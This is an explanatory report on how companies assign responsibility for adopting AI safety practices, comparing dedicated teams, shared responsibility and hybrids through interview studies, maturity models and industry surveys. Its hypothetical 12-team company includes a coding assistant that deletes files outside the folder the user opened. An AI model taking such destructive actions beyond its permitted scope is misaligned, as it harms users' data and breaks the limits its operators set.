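# Dedicated teams and shared responsibility in the adoption of AI safety practices

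## Who owns the adoption of a safety practice

Companies that build AI systems use safety practices to limit harm. These are repeatable activities, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A practice does little good until staff adopt it, meaning that they carry it out in their ordinary work and let its findings change their decisions. A company can appoint people whose main job is to get practices adopted, or it can give that job to the engineers, product managers and other staff who build and release the systems. Most research on this choice falls under responsible AI, the industry's label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns.

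A hypothetical company has 12 product teams, each of which develops its own product on top of a shared AI model and releases a new version about once a month. The chief executive decides that every team must run a safety evaluation before every release, which no team does today. The evaluation is a fixed set of tests for whether the product gives dangerous instructions, reveals private data or takes actions that the user did not authorise. One manager has to get all 12 teams to do this, and must first decide whose job it will be.

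### The arrangements, and two cases that resemble them

The manager could set up a dedicated team, meaning one or more people whose main job is to get safety practices adopted. They might run every evaluation themselves, or train the teams that build the systems and follow up until those teams run the evaluations.

Under shared responsibility, the manager instead formally assigns the evaluation to existing staff alongside their other duties. One named engineer in each building team might get half a day per release for the tests, and the engineer's boss would count that work in the yearly performance review. In a hybrid arrangement, a central team sets the standards and handles the hard cases while other staff do the routine work. In the 12-team company, a central team of two might write the tests and step in when a result is ambiguous, and the building teams would do the rest.

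In practice, companies arrange this responsibility in more varied ways. The questionnaire in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) has separate answers for a dedicated executive role, a cross-discipline team, an ethics board, an existing function that takes on the responsibility, and responsibility spread across business units. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did ethics work at technology and consulting firms. Some of those firms had dedicated responsible AI teams, while others placed the same work in trust and safety departments, which deal with abuse on a platform. Such a department counts as a dedicated team only if someone in it has the adoption of AI safety practices as their main job. Job titles are a poor guide to who does this work. Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf studied "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, who held many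 different roles and ranks, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of a hybrid. Stanford researchers wrote this case study with staff of the luxury group LVMH. It covers an enterprise of more than 50 business units, each of which has its own data systems and decides which AI it deploys. The researchers propose three layers because they think a single central board creates bottlenecks and full decentralisation produces uneven safeguards. Minimum standards apply to the whole group, a central team supplies tools, templates and training, and each unit applies them, monitors its own systems and reports incidents. The argument is plausible, but it is based on interviews, written answers and documents,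 without access to code or system data, and the researchers did not measure whether the layered approach works better.

Unlike volunteering, shared responsibility comes with a mandate, but the two are easy to confuse because in both cases ordinary staff do safety work on top of another job. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work outside their official job, and one interviewee described volunteers who struggled to fit the work into their performance evaluations. If a named engineer in the 12-team company resigns, her boss has to give the safety evaluation to someone else, whereas a volunteer's evaluation stops when they leave because nobody is required to take it over.

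Having no owner at all can also look like shared responsibility, often under the slogan that safety is everyone's job. Another of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees kept running into the question "Whose job is this?" when raising fairness problems at work. In the enterprise that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, high-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and units might deal with an incident internally without telling the rest of the group. The researchers connect this to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which it becomes hard to hold any one person to account when many people contribute to an outcome.

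Confusing shared responsibility with having no owner makes comparisons with dedicated teams misleading. Suppose the 12-team company starts with no owner, appoints a dedicated team and then runs many more evaluations. It has learned that having an owner helps, but not whether 12 named engineers with protected time would have done as well.

### Doing the work, answering for it, and deciding

"Ownership" combines three roles that a company can give to different people. The first is running the tests and writing up the results. The second is accountability, which means answering to the leadership if the evaluation does not happen or is done badly. The third is decision authority, the power to delay, change or stop a release.

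Say the 12-team company hires Dana to run the evaluations and makes her answerable for all of them. She tests one team's coding assistant and finds that it sometimes deletes files outside the folder the user opened. She reports this two days before the release. The product director reads her report, judges the fault to be rare and releases on schedule. When the assistant destroys a customer's files, Dana will have to explain to the chief executive why this happened with a product she had evaluated, even though she had no power to hold the release.

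Rakova and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team and asked whether he or she had the autonomy to make impactful decisions. The data scientist replied that "more senior people are making the decisions" and that managers were not open to scrutiny.

The same separation can exist by design, and at a high level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. Its recommendations can range from approving deployment to further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group has final authority only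 over the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 text may no longer describe how OpenAI works.

The argument for giving senior leaders the final say is that they can weigh a delay against everything else the company is doing, and they will answer publicly for the result. The argument against is that a safety team without authority can only persuade, and persuasion is weakest just before a deadline. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups recommended a veto that no competing consideration could override. People at many levels could use it, from individual employees with whistleblower protection up to board members. The researchers acknowledge that the participants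 were highly self-selected, and the recommendation is an opinion about what would work.

An organisation can delegate the work of managing a risk but not the accountability for it, according to a principle of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a forum post by a cybersecurity practitioner, repeats this principle and applies it to companies that use AI built by others. The principle also applies between teams in a single company. If Dana tests the coding assistant, the team that built it should still answer for what it does to customers' files, and the company should put that in writing before the first incident.

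So choosing an arrangement doesn't settle who has the authority to decide. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, comparing models of governance, place authority in central boards under centralised governance and spread it across units under decentralised governance. That pairing is common, but OpenAI's advisory group is central and its superiors can overrule it. Conversely, the 12-team company could let each named engineer block her own team's release.

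### Four stages of adoption

People who disagree about whether a company has adopted a practice are often talking about different stages of adoption. The practice may be written down, carried out, acted on, or effective in reducing harm, and each stage needs its own evidence.

| Stage | Evidence in the 12-team company | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | A dated policy that names the tests, the releases it covers and who answers for each | A policy is cheap to write, and the teams may never open it |
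| Carried out | Dated test results, checked against the full list of releases | A team may test after the release, or test an easier version of the product |
| Acted on | Releases that a team delayed, changed or stopped because of a result, and a written reason wherever it went ahead despite a finding | Few changes may mean safe products or weak tests |
| Harm reduced | Fewer or milder incidents than the products would otherwise have caused | Serious incidents are rare, and better reporting pushes the count up |

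Some invented figures illustrate how large the gap between the stages can be. In one quarter, the 12 teams make 36 releases and run the evaluation on 30 of them. The tests find a serious fault in six, and the teams fix two of these before release. The manager can truthfully tell the board that 83 per cent of releases went through a safety evaluation, even though four went out with serious faults that the company knew about.

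The gap between written policy and actual practice is well documented. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In some of these studies, from finance, human resources and healthcare, companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided support or people with the expertise to do it, and the testing stayed improvised. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found a similar gap where a group-wide charter formally applied to every business unit while the central means of checking compliance were still being developed. Some units included fairness measures in their evaluations, while others looked only at performance.

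A practice can also become routine without changing anything. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners worried that their processes were turning into box-ticking. One study in the review found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some of them to argue that a model was fair. An auditor who only counted completed tests would have missed the problem. The review also reports progress since 2023, including more mandatory checklists, internal audits and specialised roles. Much of this is progress in writing practices down and carrying them out, which is weaker evidence that the findings change releases.

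Everyone wants a safety practice to reduce harm, but this is the hardest result for a single company to show, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the practice. Counting incidents doesn't help with the gravest risks. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and no company can wait to see whether such events become less frequent. In practice, a manager will usually have to judge an arrangement by whether teams act on findings, and check separately that the tests can detect problems.

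### Why safety staff borrowed from change management

Change management is a set of methods for moving an organisation's staff from one way of working to another. Managers explain why the change is necessary, win over senior people, train those who must work differently, adjust what the organisation rewards and check later that old habits have not returned. John Kotter's model, one of the best known, starts with creating a sense of urgency, which *From Challenge to Change* (2025) recommends to organisations adopting AI. Safety staff took up such methods because the obstacle was often something other than a missing test. Rakova and colleagues describe people who had to do their own jobs, do the responsible AI work, redesign the structures around them and then persuade colleagues to use the new practices. Their interviewees hoped that this last task would one day be a full-time role for people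 trained in it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, based on 24 interviews, also describes leaders of such efforts turning from principles to managing change across the organisation. The two accounts share a three-part scheme and an anecdote about an employee who circulated screenshots of bad results, so they probably rest on overlapping interviews and should not count as two independent findings.

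Corporate privacy is an older precedent. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose work Rakova and colleagues discuss, recommended a privacy professional who works across departments, together with more expertise inside the business units, which is close to a hybrid arrangement. Methods from other fields may not transfer well to AI, however. *Safety culture for AI is important*, a forum post, argues that safety cultures elsewhere grew out of routines such as checklists and exercises, and that most AI risks are not suited to routines. This objection is strong for risks that nobody yet knows how to test for, but much weaker for the 12-team company, whose evaluation before each release is such a routine.

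### The comparison that would settle the question

To find out whether dedicated teams or shared responsibility works better, a researcher would compare similar organisations that use different arrangements and whose results outsiders measure in the same way.

To measure the effect of dedicated teams, we need to compare companies that are otherwise similar, because companies do not choose their arrangements at random. Deng and colleagues report that startups struggle more than large technology companies to find support for responsible AI work, and that the large companies are the ones with dedicated teams. In a simple comparison, the effects of money and size would look like effects of the teams. In several of Rakova and colleagues' cases, an organisation created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for deployment. Companies with dedicated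 teams may therefore have started with worse problems, which would make the teams look less effective than they are, or with more conscientious staff, which would make them look more effective.

The measure has to be common to all the organisations and independent of them. If one company counts completed evaluations and another asks its engineers whether they feel responsible for safety, the results cannot be compared. A review by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did avoids relying on a team's verdict on its own work. OpenAI began something of this kind in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all outside organisations, would evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessment of one company cannot show how different arrangements compare, but if several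 companies with different arrangements let in the same assessors with the same tests, the results would begin to provide evidence.

Very little existing research makes this kind of comparison. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at their work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good at showing how an arrangement fails, but not how often it fails or whether another would have worked better in the same place. A company with 12 building teams could make a similar comparison by starting some teams under one arrangement and the rest under another. That would remove the differences between companies, but with only 12 teams, one unusual team could sway the result.

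## What people inside AI companies say works and fails

Most of what is known about how dedicated teams and shared responsibility work day to day comes from interviews with the people involved. An interviewee can describe what happened when she reported a fault to a product manager a week before launch, and why she let the matter drop. A count of completed tests would not show this. Interviewees describe specific things that helped or hindered them, most of which belong more to one arrangement than the other, but few treat the two as rivals.

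### From volunteers to official roles

Rakova and colleagues spoke to their 26 practitioners in late 2019, so their findings are dated, but they show where the field started. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone. Fifteen had it as part of their official role, and about half of those had come from outside the company. Most of their employers acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Many interviewees said the subject could be taboo at work, and some got colleagues to listen by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. A few organisations already reviewed their systems before anyone outside complained, and several teams often shared the work and the accountability.

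Responsible AI work has become more of a profession. In the studies from before 2023 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, individual advocates mostly improvised. Developers came across possible biases by chance or checked for them after an informal chat, and in one study companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Later studies describe official roles, including responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Fairness specialists at some companies have built their own testing pipelines, and some staff now have performance targets that include the quality of their evaluation records.

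The trend is probably real, but the 2019 and 2024 interviews are only loosely comparable. Researchers mostly interviewed different people in the two years, and once companies had created specialist posts, researchers would naturally seek out the people who held them. One study in the review, by Vaast, avoids this problem by interviewing 26 practitioners in 2020 and returning to the same people in 2023. They perceived a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important, though this was still an impression.

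The priority companies give to responsible AI work has changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to those of 2025, mention that companies often put it behind building and releasing products. Companies seem to have created dedicated posts more readily than they have changed what they reward in other employees. This helps explain much of what interviewees say about dedicated teams.

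### What specialists add

Some safety questions need skill that an engineer with half a day to spare is unlikely to have. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali interviewed a man who recommended fairness toolkits to engineers. These toolkits compare how well a model works for different groups of people. The engineers would ask him whether they had to reach a score of 80 per cent or 85. Often neither the law nor the research gave an answer, so someone had to work out what fairness required of each product. Tools can also mislead their users. In a 2020 study that Deng and colleagues describe, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model.

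In a separate count, the same review found more than 120 papers reporting that even people whose job was responsible AI often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. A company that moves a willing project manager into the role may still have to pay for training or outside expertise.

A central team can also set one standard for everyone. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every product's development. If the assessment marked the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. Most of those who described this process liked it because it caught problems that untrained staff would have missed. Interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists. They did not expect a checklist to correct anything by itself, but a worrying answer could bring in an expert to talk it through with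 the team. Likewise, the main use of a common standard in the 12-team company seems to be picking out the two or three releases a month that need more than the routine tests.

Escalation means taking a disagreement to someone who can settle it. In 2019, whether this worked depended heavily on who raised the concern. Several practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues said that coworkers listened to their concerns because of their seniority, and whether people could resolve a conflict often depended on whom they knew and trusted. Where companies had an established way to take issues to management, interviewees said it helped. A dedicated team can maintain such a route for everyone, so that a junior engineer with a bad test result doesn't need connections. But the route's usefulness depends on the person who receives the concern. A former engineer and ethics worker told Ali and colleagues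 that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

### Where dedicated teams break down

The most common complaint is understaffing. Deng and colleagues found many studies that described responsible AI teams as severely understaffed, and practitioners who linked the shortage to burnout. Companies tended to assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first. Responsible AI teams also had to work within product teams' schedules, so they sometimes did only a superficial check when they would have liked to investigate further.

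Suppose the safety evaluation takes half a day for an engineer who knows the product, but two days for Dana, the 12-team company's only specialist, because she must first find out what has changed. Twelve releases a month would take her 24 working days, and most months have about 21. She would fall behind even if nobody got ill and no test found a fault. When Ali and colleagues asked a director at a large technology company whether he had ever consulted the fairness team, he was defending his own practice but was right about the workload: "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products."

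Product teams also tend to consult specialists late. The specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed said that teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a correction had to be rushed or was no longer feasible. They reported much better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage. One of them, a philosopher by background, thought early contact would remove most of the annoyance, and wondered why teams still left the ethics review so late. Part of the reason is that leaders set the launch date and product managers have to find time for the review. A late review may also delay the next one, because it produces demands that are hard to meet, and the team comes to see the reviewer as a source of delay and puts off the next review for as long as it can. Had the coding-assistant team consulted Dana at the design stage, it might simply have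 barred the assistant from every folder except the one the user had opened.

An outsider who is brought in on time may still not know enough about the system. Wu et al. (2025) call this the knowledge handoff challenge. Technical experts make design choices early in development, and colleagues from other backgrounds then struggle to learn what the experts chose and why. Written records would help, but Deng and colleagues found that standards for them vary between teams and that it is often unclear who has to keep them. The problem gets worse when the team building the system treats safety as the specialist's concern. Some of the product teams that Ali and colleagues heard about called the work "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all of it, although they were the only ones who understood the model. Interviews can't establish whether having a specialist makes other staff less careful,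 but researchers have measured this in other fields.

A responsible AI team will hear about little of its company's work if few colleagues know the team exists. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it is one of the few checks on the specialists' account from people outside their teams, and it suggests that the specialists were more isolated than they realised.

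Finally, a dedicated team is easy to cut or move. Reorganisations were frequent at the companies Ali and colleagues studied. One doctoral student had three different bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Each reorganisation also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done. Deng and colleagues report that design, policy and user-facing roles in this field are often insecure. Part of the reason is probably that a separate team is a visible line in the budget, which an executive can delete in one meeting. Shared responsibility is harder to abolish, but it can fade without anyone deciding to end it, as one manager after another stops protecting the time set aside for it. The board and outsiders are at least able to notice when a team is closed and ask about it.

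Some of these failures may come from the dedicated team's lack of authority rather than from having a dedicated team. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed couldn't require a change, so they relied on persuasion. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because, like people starting something new, they had little backing. One would find out who had influence in a team and make sure that person came to the meeting. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. These methods often worked and cost the company nothing, but persuasion works best on people who already half agree. Some specialists worked closely with interested teams and gave up on indifferent ones. If Dana did the same, five friendly teams might have excellent evaluations while the riskiest product had none. It is fair to conclude that a specialist team without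 authority will cover a company unevenly. The interviews include too few teams with real authority to show whether those do much better.

### The personal cost of raising a problem

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reports that people who raised serious problems did so at their own risk. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected that if a problem came up close to a launch, he would be the one to spot it and would in effect have to be the whistleblower, with no protection. He said people in that position were often too junior to be making such decisions. Another interviewee, Sam, said that calling loudly for more caution was risky because the process had no place for it and she had to appeal to the leadership.

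Many participants thought that people from marginalised backgrounds bore more of this pressure. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said that those most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up but also stay diplomatic when met with hostility. Many participants cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence of what could happen.

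These accounts describe the risks people felt, and nobody has counted how many careers suffered. The fear still matters because a specialist who expects reporting bad news to harm their career has a reason to delay it, soften it or leave. The company's evaluation results would then make its products look better than they are. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020, and a few had spoken of stress, but the researchers do not say why anyone left.

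This danger remains, and may grow, when the teams that build the product do the safety work. Dana has a boss outside the product team, but an engineer who wants to hold back her own team's release has to oppose the manager who writes her performance review. Either way, the company can lower the risk by making the report a routine duty, so that nobody has to volunteer for it, and by giving the decision to someone senior enough to bear it. Ali and colleagues also call for whistleblower protection. Deng and colleagues found other researchers who want staff to have a safe way to raise concerns outside the company, but how to support such a channel is still an open question.

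### What building teams do well

Engineers know what changed in the latest version of their product and which parts they trust least, so they can adapt a general test to it. A practice that fits their existing routine is also much easier to keep up than one that requires a separate meeting with someone they don't know. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to suit their own work and built them into the tools they already used. Earlier studies had seldom found such checklists in daily use.

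The teams that build a product are also there at the beginning, so they can act earlier than a specialist who hears about it only when someone asks for a review. According to several studies from 2024 and 2025 in the same review, many teams now look for bias in their training data and think about who might suffer from a system's mistakes while they are still deciding what problem the model should solve. Before 2023, researchers more often found that developers neglected these questions in the early design of a feature.

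There are also more engineers. With the invented figures above, 12 engineers would need a total of six working days a month for the tests that would take Dana 24. That saving depends on the engineers getting the time. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where their employer explicitly supported them in learning and using the tools. Without that support, shared responsibility adds another task to an already full day.

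### Where building teams fall short

The most obvious obstacle is that companies reward people for releasing products and bringing in revenue. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* quotes a practitioner as saying, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." Similarly, people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues in 2019 said that employers most often measured them on work that brought in revenue. Under such measures, an engineer who spends half a day on a safety evaluation, finds a fault and delays the release hurts her own figures twice, first by taking time from revenue work and then by delaying the release.

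Ali and colleagues report that some product teams assumed any change made for fairness would make their model less accurate or cost them revenue. Dave often met this fear but did not find that the models got worse in practice. A doctoral student at a company that depended on user engagement said his team could justify slowing a feature down only with concrete evidence that leaving it alone would lose the company more money. He never saw anyone produce that evidence. Dave recalled being advised early on that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make an ethics or fairness measure one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the few numbers by which it judges its success.

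Practitioners have found other ways to persuade their leaders, according to Deng and colleagues. They reduce the effort the work requires, appeal to reputation and long-term profit, point to customers who ask for it, or cite existing and coming regulation. Citing regulation seems to work best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Appealing to profit is riskier, because many practitioners found that it tended to produce surface-level compliance, and some companies did ethical work only where it suited the business. An engineer who wins support for a test because it protects the brand may lose that support when a fault is unlikely to become public.

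Skill also varies from team to team. In one study from 2022, practitioners tried to remove a model's bias between men and women by deleting the data field that recorded a person's sex. Deng and colleagues cite this as a misunderstanding of established fairness research. A model can often infer sex from other fields, so the bias can remain. If one named engineer in the 12-team company did this while another tested the results for men and women separately, both would report that they had dealt with bias, and the manager who read the reports would see no difference. Formal courses help less than one might hope, because people learn much of this work on the job. A 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues, also in the review, describes people learning responsible AI work from mentors, peers and informal groups of practitioners, and urges companies to invest in these. Somebody has to organise this learning,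 and a small central team is a natural choice.

Responsibility can remain unclear even when work is carefully divided. Rakova and colleagues found that work was missed when people were uncertain of their roles. Naming one engineer per team solves this problem for faults inside a single product, but not for faults that the products share. All 12 products in the example use the same AI model. If that model occasionally reveals private data, each engineer may see one odd result in a hundred and put it down to chance, and nobody has the job of combining their results. The same problem arises between companies. Deng and colleagues report that those who develop a general-purpose model may lack data on how people use it, while those who build on it may not know how it was designed.

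The last weakness is that people are poor judges of their own work. The director who said that small teams couldn't audit everything told Ali and colleagues that each team in his company had its own standards and that launches went through review. He said he had never noticed an ethical or fairness problem near a launch, and that such issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised his company, including his own part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms. This is one man's account, and the criticism may have concerned products he had nothing to do with. Still, a team that finds no problems may have a safe product or may not have looked hard, and nobody can tell which from the team's own report. Having engineers from one team test another's product would reduce this problem, though they would lose some of the closeness that made them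 useful.

### A framework from 90 practitioners

*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Microsoft, describes 24 dimensions on which an organisation can be more or less advanced, with five levels for each. The researchers started from 47 interviews with responsible AI specialists, who work across product teams, and with practitioners inside those teams. They then asked 56 experts at Microsoft to criticise and extend the draft in focus groups and further interviews. Some people evidently took part in both stages, since the total was 90. Two of the dimensions bear directly on the choice between dedicated teams and shared responsibility.

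| Level | Leadership and culture | When teams do the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Latent | Leaders give the work no budget and no weight in decisions | Requirements reach the team when it thought it had finished |
| 2. Emerging | The company says it values the work, but a few passionate individuals do it | At some point, but not at the start, so parts may need redoing |
| 3. Developing | There is some money and encouragement but no reward, and managers cite the pressure to ship | Early, but without the researchers and designers who study users |
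| 4. Realizing | Leaders plan long-term funding and staff, and some teams have incentives | At the start, with research on users before model development |
| 5. Leading | Every AI team has incentives, and products with major known risks stay unreleased | Before the team has settled on a product idea |

The lower levels match what people describe in the interviews. The more original claim is that the dimensions depend on each other. Vorvoreanu and colleagues place leadership, policy, expert help and tools at the base, because senior leaders are often the only people who can change them. How teams approach the work depends on that base, and the quality of the testing depends on both. But they add that a company can have all the central resources and make little progress if the teams building its products don't want to use them. On this view, a dedicated team and willing product staff need each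 other. Collaboration was the only driver of progress that came up across all 90 participants.

This is a considered consensus among people who know the work, and it leans towards combining the arrangements. It doesn't show that a company at level 4 releases safer products than one at level 2. The upper levels describe an ideal, most organisations are still near the bottom, and in 2023 the researchers had not yet piloted the model with teams at Microsoft. A later conference paper, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), keeps the 24 dimensions but presents the framework more cautiously, as an initial step towards a maturity model.

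In the 2023 document, Vorvoreanu and colleagues also sensibly advise against averaging the ratings into one score, because excellent tools do not make up for indifferent leaders, and against using the ratings to punish anyone. They want leaders and team members to rate the organisation separately. If a vice-president gives the company a 4 for leadership and the engineers give it a 2, the disagreement is a useful finding.

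### What interviews can establish, and who is missing

Interviews are good evidence of how a failure happens. When someone explains that the launch date came first, the review came last and nobody senior would defend a delay, a manager can check for each of those steps in another company. Confidence grows when separate groups of researchers hear the same sequence, and also because similar complaints come from outside Silicon Valley. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of RAI*, based on interviews and a workshop in Switzerland, lists economic constraints, structural and procedural barriers, and cultural resistance among five obstacles to responsible AI in organisations there.

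These studies can't show how often a failure happens. More than 120 of the 161 papers, about three quarters, mention the problem, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of companies neglect the work. One company may appear in several papers, and a paper may be included whether two of its participants raised the problem or all of them did. The interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues had 27 participants on average, which is usually too few to estimate a rate even from a random sample, and these samples were not random. Rakova and colleagues found participants by asking interviewees to recommend others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know each other and may share a view of the problem.

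Interviews also cannot show which arrangement works better, because companies differ in so many other ways. The comparison is harder still because accounts of dedicated teams' failures come largely from people in those teams, while many of the complaints about building teams come from specialists who were trying to influence them. Only four of the 25 people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The sample of Rakova and colleagues included six product managers and four engineers, but all of them were already involved in responsible AI. A product manager outside that work might have said that the specialists' advice was vague or came too late to use, and might sometimes have been right.

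Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews. Many of those who refused cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four of those who agreed did not allow a recording. It's hard to say which way this biases the findings, because people with the worst experiences may have been most afraid to talk, while people with no complaints may not have bothered to reply.

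Many of these researchers work in industry themselves. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for it. The maturity framework comes entirely from Microsoft. The two interview studies also had industry co-authors, from Google in one case and from Accenture and Spotify in the other. These ties probably gave the researchers access and trust that outsiders would have lacked, but may also have made them less critical of companies like their own. Because the sources share these ties, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

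Deng and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the literature. Only nine of the papers had participants from Asia. Their figures for the United States conflict, since one passage has American participants in 130 of the 161 papers, about 80 per cent, and another gives 38 per cent, but on either figure no other country supplies as many. Their search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies concern systems that classify or predict. Few examine the generative models that now write text and code or carry out tasks. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where fast work with high stakes may produce problems of its own. They also say researchers have neglected product managers, lawyers, compliance officers, procurement staff and senior executives, among other roles. The neglect of executives may be the most serious gap, because they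 decide whether to fund a team or delay a launch, and most of what the interviews contain about those decisions comes from the staff affected by them.

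## What company surveys show and how far self-reported answers can be trusted

Unlike interviews, company surveys can show roughly how common each arrangement is and whether the companies that use it also report better safety work. Consulting firms run many of these surveys. They usually ask one manager per company both who is in charge of responsible AI and how far the company's practices have developed, then turn the answers into a maturity score, a rating based on the company's own account. The main surveys do not compare dedicated teams with trained staff in the teams that build AI on any outcome measured by an outsider.

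### An owner against no owner

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) contains the figure that seems to favour a dedicated team most clearly. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the consulting firm collected answers from about 500 organisations. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment. McKinsey used their answers to rate each organisation on five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on AI agents (systems that take actions with little supervision). The average score was 2.3. Organisations with clear ownership, particularly through AI-specific governance roles or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8.

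This compares having an owner with having none. Stanford HAI ran the survey with McKinsey, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the functions that respondents named as primarily responsible for AI governance. Information security came first with 21 per cent, followed by risk and compliance (19), AI-specific roles (17), data and analytics (13), engineering (8), legal (6) and internal audit or ethics (5). Another 5 per cent said that no function was primarily responsible. The list has no entry for shared responsibility. If the 12-team company had trained one engineer in each team to run the safety evaluation, its manager would have had to name a single department or choose "no business function primarily responsible". The group without an owner, which had the lowest average, may therefore include some well-run shared arrangements.

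These shares also allow a rough estimate of the other scores. If the 5 per cent of organisations without an owner averaged 1.8 and the whole sample averaged 2.3, those with an owner must also have averaged about 2.3, roughly half a point more than those without. The 2.6 average seems to apply only to the specialist categories that McKinsey singles out. The remaining 73 per cent or so of the sample, mostly companies where an existing department held the responsibility, would have averaged about 2.2. Companies with specialist owners therefore scored an estimated 0.4 higher than those with other owners, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 0.2 to 0.5. This is the closest the survey comes to the comparison a manager needs, but it is still an imperfect substitute because an information security department is different from a team that builds AI systems.

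The group without an owner is also small, at about 25 organisations (five per cent of 500). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a guess, chance alone could move the group's average by about 0.3 in either direction.

PwC (2025) asked a question closer to the choice between dedicated teams and shared responsibility. Between 26 September and 2 October 2025, it surveyed 310 American business leaders, all directors or above, and asked which function had primary responsibility for driving responsible AI and AI governance. Respondents could give only one answer. Fifty-six per cent named what PwC calls first-line teams (IT, engineering, data and AI), so at most 44 per cent can have chosen the separate answer "Shared responsibility (cross-functional)". In PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026), 28 per cent of respondents reported a shared cross-functional model, 28 per cent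 named data or AI teams, 21 per cent IT or engineering, and 12 per cent legal or compliance. Companies in the two countries seem to be at a similar stage. PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI practices are still in their infancy in Ireland* reports that 77 per cent of Irish respondents had started on responsible AI, against 82 per cent in earlier American research. This similarity alone does not justify using the Irish 28 per cent as an estimate for the United States.

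PwC uses "shared responsibility" to mean that several departments lead together, perhaps through a committee. In this report, the term means something close to having twelve named engineers each run the evaluation for their own team, which PwC would count as first-line leadership. But PwC would also count Dana, the specialist at the 12-team company, as first-line leadership if she worked in its AI department. The 56 per cent figure for first-line leadership therefore mixes the two arrangements, and nobody can work out the proportions from the published answers.

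### When the score already contains the answer

Another problem with McKinsey's comparison is that two of its five dimensions concern governance. One presumably covers who is responsible for AI, and the other covers the governance of AI agents. A company can therefore improve its rating on these dimensions just by putting someone in charge of AI, even if its teams run no more tests than before.

How much of the difference this could explain depends on how McKinsey calculates the overall score. Stanford HAI describes four levels, from having developed basic practices (level 1) to having comprehensive, proactive practices in full operation (level 4), so a company can rise by at most three levels on any dimension. If the overall score is a simple average of the five dimensions and having an owner affects only governance, it can add at most 0.6 to the score, which is less than the observed difference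 of 0.8. If having an owner also affects the governance of agents, the maximum is 1.2, which is enough to explain the whole difference.

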